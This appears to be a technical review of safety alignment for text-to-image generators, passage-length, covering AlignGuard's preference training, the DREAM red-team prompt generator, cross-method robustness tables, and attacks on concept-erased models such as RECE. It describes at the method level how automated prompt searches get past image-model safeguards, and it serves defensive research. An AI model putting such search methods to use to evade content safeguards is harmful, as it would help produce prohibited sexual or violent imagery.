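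The method assumes that unsafe captions produce unsafe pictures, but often they don't. Classifiers flagged 43 percent of the pictures as unsafe in one of the paper's tables and 51 percent in another. Unless the classifiers missed many unsafe pictures, about half of the training pairs contrast two acceptable pictures. Liu and colleagues don't describe any step that removes those pairs.

AlignGuard's safe captions were also meant to stay close to their unsafe partners, so that the two pictures in each pair would differ mainly in the harm. But the rewriting instructions call for a very positive sentence and even allow one with the opposite meaning. A generator trained on such pairs could partly learn to produce cheerful pictures rather than grim ones.

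### The DPO loss for diffusion models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) was a method for language models before researchers adapted it to image generators. It assumes that each image x has a score r(x, p) for how desirable it is as a response to prompt p. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers image x⁺ to image x⁻:

P(x⁺ preferred to x⁻) = σ(r(x⁺, p) − r(x⁻, p)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

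If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A developer could train a separate network to estimate the scores, but DPO makes this unnecessary, as the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes. It derives the score from the model in training. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) gives the formula, here in slightly different symbols:

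r(x, p) = β log[π_new(x|p) / π_old(x|p)] + log Z

Here π_old(x|p) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model generates x from the prompt, π_new(x|p) is the same probability for the model in training, and β is a constant. An image scores well if training has made it more likely. Z is the same for both images, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct choice:

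−log σ(β log[π_new(x⁺|p)/π_old(x⁺|p)] − β log[π_new(x⁻|p)/π_old(x⁻|p)])

A diffusion model can't supply these probabilities directly, because countless sequences of denoising steps could produce the same image. The adapted method, Diffusion-DPO, starts with a loss defined over a whole sequence. It then uses Jensen's inequality to derive an upper bound on that loss, which training can estimate from one random step at a time. Finally, it replaces the probabilities at that step with prediction errors, since a network that accurately predicts the noise in an image is more likely to generate such an image.

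Let E(x, p) be the denoising network's usual training error, ‖n − Φ(z_t, c)‖², on image x with prompt p. The loss becomes

L_DPO(x⁺, x⁻, p) = −log σ(−β{[E_new(x⁺, p) − E_old(x⁺, p)] − [E_new(x⁻, p) − E_old(x⁻, p)]})

Some versions, such as the one in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), also weight the loss by noise level.

AlignGuard applies this loss twice to every example and prefers the safe picture both times. With the unsafe prompt as p, the network learns to draw something safe, and with the safe prompt as p, it learns to keep following harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues dropped the safe-prompt loss, the CLIP score fell from 32.32 to 30.78, as expected. Surprisingly, the share of unsafe images on CoProV2 also rose, from 7 to 16 percent.

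### One training pair in numbers

The following errors are invented. Both pictures go through the network with the unsafe prompt, and β is 10.

| Picture | Error of the original model | Error after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Unsafe | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

The original model has a lower error on the unsafe picture because that picture fits the prompt. At the start of training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After the changes in the table, the difference in curly brackets is −0.04 − 0.04 = −0.08, and the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.37.

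The model still predicts the unsafe picture slightly better, with an error of 0.24 against 0.26 for the safe one, but the loss has nearly halved because it measures only the change from the original model. The pair's influence on the next update is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.31, so training gradually shifts toward pairs that the model hasn't learned yet.

One weakness of the loss is that it can stay the same even if the model gets worse at drawing both pictures. Suppose the error on the safe picture had risen to 0.34 and the error on the unsafe one to 0.32. The changes would be +0.04 and +0.12, the difference would again be −0.08, and the loss would again be 0.37. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual effect as a nudge towards the preferred picture, anchored to the original model, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the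 preferred picture improves.

The choice of preferred picture strongly affects the results. Training with the paired safe picture left 7 percent of generated pictures unsafe, with an FID of 70.96. Because chatbots usually refuse unsafe requests, Liu and colleagues also tried two visual refusals as the preferred picture. A plain black image left 21 percent unsafe and raised FID to 85.38. A warning sign over the unsafe picture left 16 percent unsafe, with slightly better utility than the paired picture.

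### Seven experts and one merged module

Whether a picture is harmful often depends on context. A knife is fine in a kitchen, for example, but may not be in a scene of harassment. Liu and colleagues suspected that one module would struggle to learn all seven categories of harmful content, so they trained a separate "safety expert" for each.

Each expert is a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a matrix ΔW to a frozen weight matrix W. ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, so if W is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 4 needs 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Training one expert on a single graphics processor took about two hours for Stable Diffusion and 18 for SDXL.

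Running seven experts side by side would be slow, and adding them together could make them interfere. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a merging procedure, Co-Merge, which works as follows:

1. Take 100 unsafe training prompts, spread evenly over the categories.
2. Run every prompt with each expert in turn and record how strongly each of the expert's neurons responds.
3. For each neuron position, count how often each expert gave the strongest response.
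4. Copy that neuron from the expert with the highest count.

For example, if the violence expert responds most strongly at one position for 60 of the 100 prompts, the merged LoRA uses that expert's neuron there. The method worked almost as well with only ten prompts, leaving 8 percent of images unsafe.

The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated unsafe images from CoProV2's test prompts. Liu and colleagues judged the images with Q16 and the nudity detector NudeNet, neither of which they used in training.

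| Category | No alignment | Own expert | Best other expert | One LoRA for all | Merged experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 49% | 11% | 17% | 17% | 6% |
| Harassment | 48% | 16% | 14% | 21% | 6% |
| Violence | 54% | 16% | 19% | 22% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 59% | 25% | 16% | 22% | 7% |
| Sexual | 54% | 16% | 11% | 16% | 7% |
| Shocking | 52% | 19% | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Illegal | 44% | 12% | 11% | 18% | 4% |

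AlignGuard does about as well on violence and illegal activity, which R.A.C.E. and S-GRACE struggled with, as on the other categories. The comparison is loose because AlignGuard was tested here on ordinary captions, while those two methods failed mostly under adaptive searches. Still, the result supports the idea that examples describe such concepts better than their names do.

The experts were not very specialised. In five of the seven categories, an expert trained on a different category beat the category's own expert. The hate expert did best on sexual content and on self-harm. This weakens Liu and colleagues' explanation that merging works because each expert stores its knowledge in different neurons. Co-Merge may instead work by producing a stronger correction, because it always picks the neurons that respond most. Consistent with this, averaging the experts' weights left 14 percent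 of images unsafe but kept a higher CLIP score than Co-Merge, 33.40 against 32.32.

The single LoRA is also a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues give its average as 16 percent, but its results for the seven categories average about 20 percent. A higher-rank LoRA might have narrowed the gap with AlignGuard. Raising AlignGuard's rank from 4 to 8 cut the unsafe share from 7 to 3 percent, though FID worsened from 70.96 to 73.42.

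### What "seven times more concepts" means

Liu and colleagues state that AlignGuard removes seven times more harmful concepts than earlier methods. They compare its 723 concepts with a limit of about 100, beyond which they say existing erasure methods damage the generator. To check this, they gave three older methods either the seven category names or all 723 concepts.

| Method | What it received | Unsafe images, CoProV2 | FID | CLIP score |
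|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 7 names | 27% | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| SLD | 723 concepts | 28% | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD | 7 names | 22% | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| ESD | 723 concepts | 10% | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 7 names | 33% | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| UCE | 723 concepts | 2% | 245.36 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard | Prompts and pictures for 723 concepts | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

With all 723 concepts, UCE rarely generated unsafe images because it could hardly generate the requested images at all. ESD also broke down. SLD did not, although Liu and colleagues write that all the baselines collapsed. It offered little protection with either list.

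AlignGuard can train on far more concepts than ESD or UCE without ruining the generator, which is a real advantage. But the generator hasn't necessarily lost 723 separate abilities. The results are averages over categories, so they don't show the effect on each concept. The concepts also overlap so much that their number is a poor measure of how much the training removed. Training on hate alone cut unsafe images for sexual prompts from 54 to 11 percent.

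### New concepts, human prompts and attacks

Liu and colleagues also tested prompts from outside CoProV2, including 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts that the dataset doesn't contain. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2 test prompts | 51% → 7% | 51% → 12% | 49% → 9% |
| 200 new concepts | 41% → 6% | not reported | 45% → 6% |
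| I2P | 36% → 11% | 35% → 12% | 31% → 8% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52% → 16% | 55% → 17% | 47% → 11% |
| FID | 69.77 → 70.96 | 70.45 → 71.99 | 68.90 → 75.20 |
| CLIP score | 33.52 → 32.32 | 34.99 → 34.13 | 35.60 → 34.67 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the relative reduction was 86 percent for the CoProV2 test prompts and 85 percent for the new concepts, but only 69 percent for the human-written prompts in I2P and Unsafe Diffusion. Protection apparently carried over almost completely to new topics, but less well to new ways of writing prompts. A developer who wants to broaden such a dataset might therefore gain more from adding a new source of prompts than from adding more harms to the list.

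More data of the same kind didn't consistently help either. Training on 10 percent of CoProV2 left 10 percent of images unsafe, training on half the dataset left 17 percent, and training on all of it left 7 percent.

AlignGuard preserved utility well by the usual measures, except for SDXL's FID, and the variety of the pictures hardly changed. FID is around 70 throughout because Liu and colleagues used only 3,000 captions, so these scores aren't comparable with the 15 to 20 in other papers.

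For the attacks, Liu and colleagues started from CoProV2 test prompts and altered them with four search methods. These are the shares of unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Search method | No alignment | ESD | AlignGuard | Relative reduction by AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 43% | 22% | 8% | 81% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 67% | 43% | 12% | 82% |
| SneakyPrompt | 57% | 21% | 9% | 84% |
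| P4D | 48% | 23% | 7% | 85% |

AlignGuard did almost as well here as on unaltered prompts, even though it hadn't trained on the output of any search. But the unaltered test prompts produced unsafe images 51 percent of the time, more often than the prompts from MMA-Diffusion or P4D. Those two searches seem to have made the prompts less dangerous, so AlignGuard's results against them are weak evidence that it resists attack.

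Liu and colleagues don't say whether they ran the prompt searches against the aligned model. This matters little for Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which need only the text encoder that AlignGuard leaves unchanged, but it matters a lot for P4D, which adapts its prompts to the target model. An unsafe share of 7 percent would be impressive if the prompts came from new searches against the aligned model, but unremarkable if they were stored from earlier searches.

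### Later tests by other researchers

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with prompts from the same four searches and sexual prompts from I2P. The attack success rate averaged 36.5 percent across the five sources. SneakyPrompt's rate was only 8.9 percent, down from 21.8 percent without alignment. The other four sources must therefore have averaged about 43 percent.

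That is several times the unsafe share in the original paper. The newer tests appear to focus on nudity, whereas Liu and colleagues attacked prompts from all seven categories, which may explain part of the gap. Yousaf and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, SAGE, which averaged 12.2 percent. Even so, a developer shouldn't expect the original paper's low figures to hold for another generator and set of prompts.

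AlignGuard did better on utility. Yousaf and colleagues argue that FID and CLIP score miss many mistakes, such as the wrong number of objects or the wrong colour, so they used TIFA, which checks each picture against questions about its prompt. AlignGuard lowered the TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9, a slightly smaller drop than SAGE caused. The score for pictures of actions fell most, from 72.3 to 66.9. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AdvUnlearn caused a much larger drop, from 76.3 to 63.1. Yousaf and colleagues link such losses to retrained text encoders that push the embeddings of different prompts closer together, a problem that AlignGuard avoids by leaving the encoder unchanged.

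Neither FID nor TIFA measures how AlignGuard responds to an unsafe request. Sample pictures in *SPOT* (2026), which presents a competing method, suggest that the images AlignGuard substitutes for unsafe ones can be odd. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it produced notebooks for violent prompts and simple cartoons for self-harm prompts. It also produced simplified pictures for some harmless COCO captions, particularly on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. These are selected examples, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

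### Prompts from a list and prompts from a search

Mistral-Nemo-Instruct wrote CoProV2's unsafe prompts from a list of harms, without any information about where the generator was weak. A search method instead keeps a prompt because the target failed on it. *The DREAM-17k Unsafe Prompt Dataset* contains prompts found by search, in sets of 1,024. Each set comes from a run of DREAM on a particular generator or filter, and the dataset's developers offer it for safety fine-tuning as well as testing.

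CoProV2 is built from a list of concepts and covers a broader range of harms, including harassment and self-harm, while DREAM-17k covers only sexual and violent content. But each unsafe caption in CoProV2 has to contain the name of its concept, so the dataset gives the generator few examples of innocent-sounding requests that lead to prohibited pictures. Searches that write readable sentences can supply those examples. They also reduce the labelling problem, because a developer can save the picture that made the search count a prompt as a success, instead of assuming that an unsafe caption produced an unsafe picture. However, prompts from one search method may share patterns, and the generator may learn those patterns instead of the harm.

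AlignGuard's training recipe accepts both kinds of data, and Li and colleagues later used it with prompts from DREAM. The red-team prompt replaces the unsafe caption, and the remaining steps stay the same, though two of them need more care. A language model can't sensibly rewrite a nonsense string from MMA-Diffusion, so the developer would have to rewrite the plain request that the search started from. And if a red-team prompt already sounds harmless, the rewrite may barely differ from it and produce another prohibited picture. Training would then reward that picture as the safe one, so a person, or at least a classifier, has to check the preferred images.

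AlignGuard trains once on a fixed dataset. For adversarial training, a developer would have to build new pairs from the aligned model's failures in every round. Finding those failures with a search as slow as P4D would take far longer than the training.

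## DREAM: training on one method's prompts and testing on another's

A search method as slow as P4D is a poor source of training data. DREAM takes about 12 hours to learn to write red-team prompts and can then produce thousands of them with little further computation. Li and colleagues, who built DREAM, used its prompts to harden Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also hardened separate copies of the model with prompts from each of three older search methods, then tested every hardened model on every method's prompts.

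The model trained on DREAM's prompts resisted other methods' prompts about as well as it resisted DREAM's own. The models trained on older methods' prompts were mostly somewhat less resistant to prompts from other methods. The most likely reason is that DREAM's prompts are more varied, but the experiment doesn't establish this because the training sets also differed in other ways.

### Learning a distribution of prompts

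Most older search methods change one starting prompt until the generator produces a prohibited image, save the result, and start again with another prompt. Nothing learned in one run helps the next, and similar starting prompts tend to lead to similar results.

DREAM instead trains a language model, Gemma-2-27b-it, to write prompts that make the target system fail. Each update changes how likely the model is to write many different prompts, so what it learns from one failure can help it find others. DREAM only needs to submit prompts and receive images, and its prompts are readable sentences.

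Let p(x) be the probability that the language model writes prompt x. Training minimises the average of

H(x) + λS(x) + (1/β) log p(x)

H(x) is low when the resulting picture closely matches a short description of the prohibited content, according to the vision-language model BLIP-2. S(x) is the prompt's average similarity to the other prompts the language model writes. The last term grows when the language model puts most of its probability on a few prompts. The constants λ and β set the balance between the terms. With H alone, the language model could write one successful prompt over and over. The other two terms penalise that repetition.

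DREAM's S term makes the prompts more varied but lowers their success rate. Against the concept-erased model CA, adding the term reduced the success rate from 90.8 percent to 76.4 percent. It also reduced the average cosine similarity between all pairs of prompt embeddings from 0.70 to 0.58, where lower means more varied. A developer who wants training data may prefer the more varied set, since training on another rewording of a known failure probably improves the generator very little.

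On the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, DREAM's sexual prompts had an average similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.49 for the human-written I2P prompts. Thirty volunteers also rated DREAM's prompts about as varied as human-written ones. Drawing several thousand prompts instead of about a thousand hardly changed their variety or success rate, so a developer could easily collect a larger training set.

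### Reading the matrix

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Safety-DPO, the preference training from AlignGuard, separately on prompts from P4D, FLIRT, MMA-Diffusion and DREAM. They tested the resulting models on prompts from all four methods and on I2P. In the table below, each row is a model, each column is a set of test prompts, and each figure is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of three images was unsafe.

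**Sexual content**

| Model trained on | I2P | P4D | FLIRT | MMA-Diffusion | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 51.5 | 78.0 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| P4D | 21.6 | **16.0** | 31.6 | 33.3 | 52.0 |
| FLIRT | 15.5 | 28.0 | **11.7** | 23.3 | 45.0 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 23.7 | 32.0 | 30.0 | **13.3** | 44.8 |
| DREAM | 10.3 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 3.4 | **12.1** |

**Violence**

| Model trained on | I2P | P4D | FLIRT | MMA-Diffusion | DREAM |
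|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 13.9 | 42.0 | 60.5 | 73.9 | 85.4 |
| P4D | 3.6 | **2.0** | 16.7 | 23.0 | 45.0 |
| FLIRT | 8.6 | 8.0 | **5.0** | 8.3 | 46.7 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | **0.0** | 13.3 |
| DREAM | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | **3.3** |

The bold diagonal shows how each model handled prompts from the method it trained on. A high number there would mean the training had failed even on familiar prompts. The other cells show how much protection carried over to prompts from another method.

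Comparisons are safest within a column, where every model gets the same kind of prompt. Comparisons along a row also need to account for the original model's rates. For example, the DREAM-trained model scored about 10 percent on both I2P and P4D, but the original model scored 51.5 percent on I2P and 78.0 percent on P4D, so the training removed a larger share of P4D's successes.

For sexual content, the relative reductions were as follows:

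| Model trained on | Own method's prompts | Other older searches | DREAM's prompts | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 79% | 63–66% | 44% | 58% |
| FLIRT | 87% | 64–74% | 51% | 70% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 85% | 59–67% | 51% | 54% |
| DREAM | 87% | 87–96% | 87% | 80% |

Training on any one method's prompts helped against all the others. But a developer who trained on P4D's prompts and tested only on P4D would have seen a 79 percent reduction, while more than half of DREAM's prompts still worked. The DREAM-trained model lost no protection against prompts from an older search method, and only a little against prompts written by people.

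The model trained on DREAM's prompts did best against MMA-Diffusion's unreadable strings, although it had trained on ordinary sentences. This makes sense because Safety-DPO changes the denoising network, which receives nearly the same vectors from these strings as from a plain unsafe request. Protection carried over less well in the other direction. The model trained on MMA-Diffusion's strings still failed on 44.8 percent of DREAM's sexual prompts.

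For violence, the DREAM-trained model's lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues write that prompts had the lowest success rate against it on every test set, but it tied with the MMA-Diffusion model on two of the five. On P4D's prompts, the two models were two percentage points apart. The largest difference was on DREAM's prompts, where 13.3 percent succeeded against the MMA-Diffusion model and 3.3 percent against the DREAM model.

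#### How many prompts are behind each cell

Some of these test sets appear to have been small, judging from the percentages. Every result on P4D's prompts is a multiple of 2 percent, which is consistent with a set of 50 prompts. Most of the hardened models' results on FLIRT's and MMA-Diffusion's prompts are consistent with sets of about 60, as are their results on DREAM's violence prompts. The results on DREAM's sexual prompts are consistent with the full set of 1,024.

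If those counts are right, 13.3 and 3.3 percent correspond to eight prompts and two, a difference that could easily be chance. The DREAM-trained model also beat the P4D, FLIRT and MMA-Diffusion models on their own sexual prompts, which is surprising, but this could easily be chance too, since each gap is only two to six prompts. The results on DREAM's sexual prompts are much more reliable, because a difference between 12 and 45 percent on about a thousand prompts is too large to be chance.

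### Does coverage explain the result?

Li and colleagues say only that the result "indirectly suggests" DREAM's prompts cover more of the ways the generator can fail. If so, a prompt from P4D or FLIRT will usually resemble something in DREAM's training set, while many of DREAM's prompts will resemble nothing in P4D's or FLIRT's. Training on DREAM's prompts should then protect well against the older methods, and training on theirs should protect poorly against DREAM, which is what happened with sexual content.

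Variety doesn't predict how the older methods rank, however, which is evidence against it being the main cause. FLIRT's sexual prompts were by far the least varied, with an average similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for MMA-Diffusion and 0.60 for P4D. Yet the FLIRT-trained model did best of the three on I2P and about as well as the MMA-Diffusion model on DREAM's prompts. The P4D model, trained on the most varied prompts of the three, did worst on DREAM's.

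The results for violence do not support the explanation either. P4D's prompts were again more varied than MMA-Diffusion's (0.58 against 0.65), but 45.0 percent of DREAM's prompts succeeded against the model trained on P4D's prompts, compared with 13.3 percent against the model trained on MMA-Diffusion's.

Average similarity is also a poor measure of coverage. Suppose a set of 1,000 prompts contains just ten different sentences, each repeated 100 times. If any two different sentences have a similarity of 0.5, the average over all pairs is

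(99 × 1 + 900 × 0.5) / 999 ≈ 0.55

Ten sentences cover very little, yet they get the same score as DREAM's violence prompts. The score is even harder to interpret for MMA-Diffusion, because the embedding model is designed for ordinary language and its distances between nonsense strings may mean nothing. A better measure of coverage would count how many of the generator's known failures have a close neighbour in the training set, perhaps judging closeness with the generator's own text encoder.

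#### What else differed between the training sets

The number of prompts is the most worrying difference, because P4D generates them so slowly. If the 50 prompts in P4D's test set were also the only ones available for training, the DREAM model may have learned from about twenty times as many examples. That alone could explain much of its lead over the P4D model. It would explain less of its lead over the MMA-Diffusion model, because MMA-Diffusion's public collection is nearly as large as DREAM's set.

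The prompts also differed in how often they worked. On the original model, 92.2 percent of DREAM's sexual prompts succeeded, compared with 78.0 percent of P4D's. For violence, the rates were 85.4 and 42.0 percent. As with AlignGuard's own dataset, prompts that don't produce unsafe pictures make poor training pairs. In the violence table, the more successful a model's training prompts were, the better it did on average against the other searches' prompts. But success rate can't explain the results for sexual content, because FLIRT's and MMA-Diffusion's prompts worked almost as often as DREAM's and gave much weaker protection.

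The prompts' readability may have mattered too, because nonsense strings are hard to rewrite into the safe counterparts that Safety-DPO needs. That would favour DREAM and FLIRT equally over MMA-Diffusion.

The violence results on I2P have a separate problem, because Li and colleagues took some of the violence examples that guide DREAM's language model from I2P itself. The DREAM-trained model's 1.4 percent therefore does not come from a test on a completely unfamiliar source. The examples for sexual content came from another dataset, so the 10.3 percent on I2P is better evidence.

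The sexual-content table makes coverage a plausible reason for DREAM's lead, since no single alternative explains its advantage over all three older methods. The violence table gives this explanation little support.

### An earlier result with image classifiers

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) had asked a similar question about image classifiers years earlier, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained small classifiers to withstand different kinds of tampering with a picture. One kind changes every pixel slightly. Another limits the total change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. A third rotates and shifts the whole picture.

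They then attacked each finished classifier directly, so these are fresh-search tests. The table shows results on CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. A picture counts as correct only if the classifier withstands both kinds of attack named at the top of the column.

| Classifier trained against | Slight changes everywhere, and large changes to a few pixels | Slight changes everywhere, and rotation |
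|---|---|---|
| Slight changes everywhere | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Only the other kind | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both kinds | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit if one protection cost the other nothing | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The classifiers trained against one kind of attack often failed almost completely against another. Training on both kinds helped a great deal, but the result was still about five points worse than using a separate classifier for each attack. As in the DREAM matrix, protection could carry over better in one direction than the other. The classifier trained against large changes to a few pixels resisted slight changes across the whole image fairly well, but the reverse wasn't true.

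Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in some cases no classifier can withstand both kinds of attack. In their example, the label y is either +1 or −1, and the classifier can rely on two sorts of clue. The strong clue x₀ equals y most of the time. Each of the many weak clues x₁ to x_d is mostly noise, but its average is yη, where η is a small number, so the weak clues are informative when added together.

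An attacker who can change every clue by 2η can move the average of each weak clue from yη to −yη, while x₀ hardly changes. The weak clues together then point to the wrong label, which fools a classifier that relies on them. An attacker who can instead change the clues by a total of 2 can use all of it to reverse x₀ and fool a classifier that relies on x₀. The proof shows that any classifier, including one that combines the clues, has an average error of at least 50 percent under the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

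Defences against different red-team prompts don't seem to conflict so sharply. In both DREAM tables, every hardened model did better than the original on every set of prompts. This is probably because P4D, FLIRT and DREAM use different words to get much the same pictures, so training the generator not to produce those pictures helps against all three. Tramèr and Boneh's attacks exploit different features of the input, and a defence against one can make a classifier depend more on the features another exploits.

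However, their results make the DREAM-trained model's wins on other methods' prompts look suspicious. A broadly trained model would normally do slightly worse than a specialist on prompts from the method the specialist was trained on. If the wins are real, the specialists probably had too few prompts or too little training, in which case the matrix understates what training on P4D's and FLIRT's prompts could achieve.

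Training on two kinds of attack doesn't guarantee protection against a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR10 classifier on both rotations and slight pixel changes. Its accuracy fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent when they combined the two attacks, using a smaller amount of each. A generator trained on prompts from several search methods could also fail on prompts that share features of two of them.

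### What happens when DREAM adapts

The matrix consists of tests with stored prompts, but Li and colleagues also report a small test in which DREAM could adapt. The model hardened on a fixed set of DREAM's prompts had failed on 12.1 percent of them. After 50 more steps of training the prompt writer, apparently against the hardened model, 21.8 percent of its prompts succeeded. A full DREAM run takes about 300 steps, so a full search would probably find more prompts that succeed, though 21.8 percent is far below the original 92.2 percent.

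They then tried adversarial training. They updated DREAM for 50 steps, updated the generator with Safety-DPO for 50 steps, and repeated this about six times.

| Test | Trained once on a fixed set | Trained in alternation |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 12.1% | 5.3% |
| DREAM with 50 more steps | 21.8% | 8.7% |

This is promising because six rounds of 50 steps require only about as much searching as one full DREAM run. Utility, measured by CLIP score, fell modestly. The original model scored 30.98, the one trained on the fixed set scored 31.17, and the one from alternating training scored 30.03.

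Li and colleagues state that alternating training lowered success rates across diverse attacks, but both examples they give use DREAM. The figures therefore show that the generator learned to resist the search it trained against, but not whether alternating with DREAM also gives better protection against P4D, FLIRT or a search not used in training.

### A test that would settle the question

The experiment could be repeated with a few changes, preferably by researchers with no stake in any of the search methods. *DREAM* compares its own method with competing ones, and even careful authors usually know best how to get good results from their own system.

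To test variety by itself, the researchers could run DREAM with and without its S term and train one generator on each set of prompts. The sets should be the same size and contain only prompts that worked, each paired with a checked safe picture. Any difference in protection would then be much easier to attribute to variety. To test quantity, they could train on 50, 200 and 1,000 prompts from the same DREAM run. Training on equal numbers of prompts from P4D, FLIRT and MMA-Diffusion would show whether combining older methods can match DREAM.

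Every search should then run again against each hardened model, along with at least one search that supplied no training prompts. Reliably distinguishing a 10 percent success rate from a 20 percent one takes about 200 prompts per model. P4D would need about 100 hours to search that many, compared with about 12 hours for a new DREAM run, so the P4D test may have to be shortened. Some of the searches should use gradients and some should not. Tramèr and Boneh found that classifiers trained on a simpler set of images, handwritten digits, seemed to resist several gradient-based attacks but classified only about half of the images correctly under attacks that didn't use gradients.

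People should judge at least a sample of the images without knowing which model made them. Li and colleagues relied on the automatic classifier MHSC, which had a 2.4 percent false alarm rate on one standard test set. Even at that rate, a perfectly safe model could have a measured success rate of about 7 percent, so some of the 8 to 12 percent remaining in the sexual table may be false alarms. This hardly affects comparisons with rates near 50 percent, but it makes the best models hard to rank.

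The generator should also be newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, because, as with AEGIS, hardening results may not carry over to later models.

Li and colleagues have published DREAM's code and the DREAM-17k prompts. They regenerated some of the prompts after finishing the paper, so training on the published set won't exactly reproduce the matrix. They recommend using the code to retrain DREAM on each system a developer wants to evaluate.

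## New searches against models that were already hardened

Researchers can test a hardened model only with the searches that exist when they publish it. RECE and AdvUnlearn both appeared in 2024, and other groups have since attacked the hardened models with newer searches that the models' developers couldn't have trained on.

### DREAM against RECE

Li and colleagues also used DREAM to attack several concept-erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One target was RECE, which calculates embeddings that would restore an erased concept and erases those too. The table gives the percentage of sexual prompts for which at least one of three images was unsafe.

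| Source of prompts | No defence | CA | ESD | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (written by people) | 51.5 | 11.7 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 83.0 | 36.4 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 13.6 |
| P4D | 78.0 | 52.0 | 43.3 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| FLIRT | 91.8 | 26.0 | 17.1 | 48.5 | 10.7 |
| JailFuzzer | 72.4 | 31.5 | 23.8 | 51.9 | 35.9 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 91.0 | 44.9 | 35.9 | 59.9 | 52.2 |
| DREAM | 92.2 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 89.0 | 91.3 |

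Judging by the first four rows, RECE is the best of these defences. Against DREAM it was the worst, and 91.3 percent is practically the rate for the unprotected model. The image classifier wrongly flags only 2 to 7 percent of safe images, which is far too few to explain that figure. The rounds of erasure that RECE adds to UCE helped a great deal against FLIRT and somewhat against P4D, but not at all against DREAM. (The paper's text puts DREAM above 79 percent on every model, but its own table has lower figures for CA and ESD.)

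These are old generators, but newer ones are also vulnerable. DREAM succeeded with 82.5 percent of its sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, whose developers reportedly removed some unsafe images from the training data.

#### Which searches attacked RECE itself

Li and colleagues state that P4D, FLIRT, JailFuzzer and DREAM adapt to each target, so those rows are fresh-search tests. The I2P row is a stored-prompt test. Li and colleagues don't classify UnlearnDiffAtk or MMA-Diffusion, but they report how similar the prompts in each set are to one another. I2P's sexual prompts have a similarity of 0.49 for every target because the prompts are always the same. MMA-Diffusion's similarity is 0.63 for every target, so its prompts were very probably reused too. UnlearnDiffAtk's similarity also hardly changes, but this is weak evidence of reuse because the method keeps most of each starting prompt.

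Replayed prompts from MMA-Diffusion did better against RECE than new searches with P4D, FLIRT and JailFuzzer, so a new search isn't automatically a harder test.

The older searches may also be stronger than their rates in the table indicate. Yin and colleagues list success rates of about 65 percent for both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk against RECE, compared with 16.0 and 13.6 percent in the table. They used an earlier version of Stable Diffusion and a different judge, which flagged many mild images. The table's P4D rate also appears to come from only 50 prompts, which would mean eight successes. The gap between DREAM and P4D is therefore uncertain, but DREAM's rate leaves little doubt that RECE failed against it.

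#### How much of this was adaptation

Li and colleagues trained a prompt writer on CA, then used it on other models, first unchanged and then after a little more training.

| Prompt writer | ESD | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CA only | 57.4% | 77.4% | 75.5% |
| Trained on CA, then 50 steps on the new target | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.9% |
| Trained fully on the target | 72.1% | 89.0% | 91.3% |

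DREAM's prompt writer succeeded against RECE with three quarters of its prompts without prior exposure to RECE, so most of what DREAM exploits must be a weakness that RECE shares with CA. Replaying stored prompts from DREAM, but not from I2P, would have revealed this weakness. In this case, the choice of search mattered more than whether the search could adapt to the model.

### AutoPrompt against AdvUnlearn

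AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder to resist embeddings that bring back an erased concept. AutoPrompt trains a language model to extend harmless prompts with readable text, and it only needs to query the target model. Liu and colleagues, who developed AutoPrompt, are not the group that developed Latent Guard and AlignGuard.

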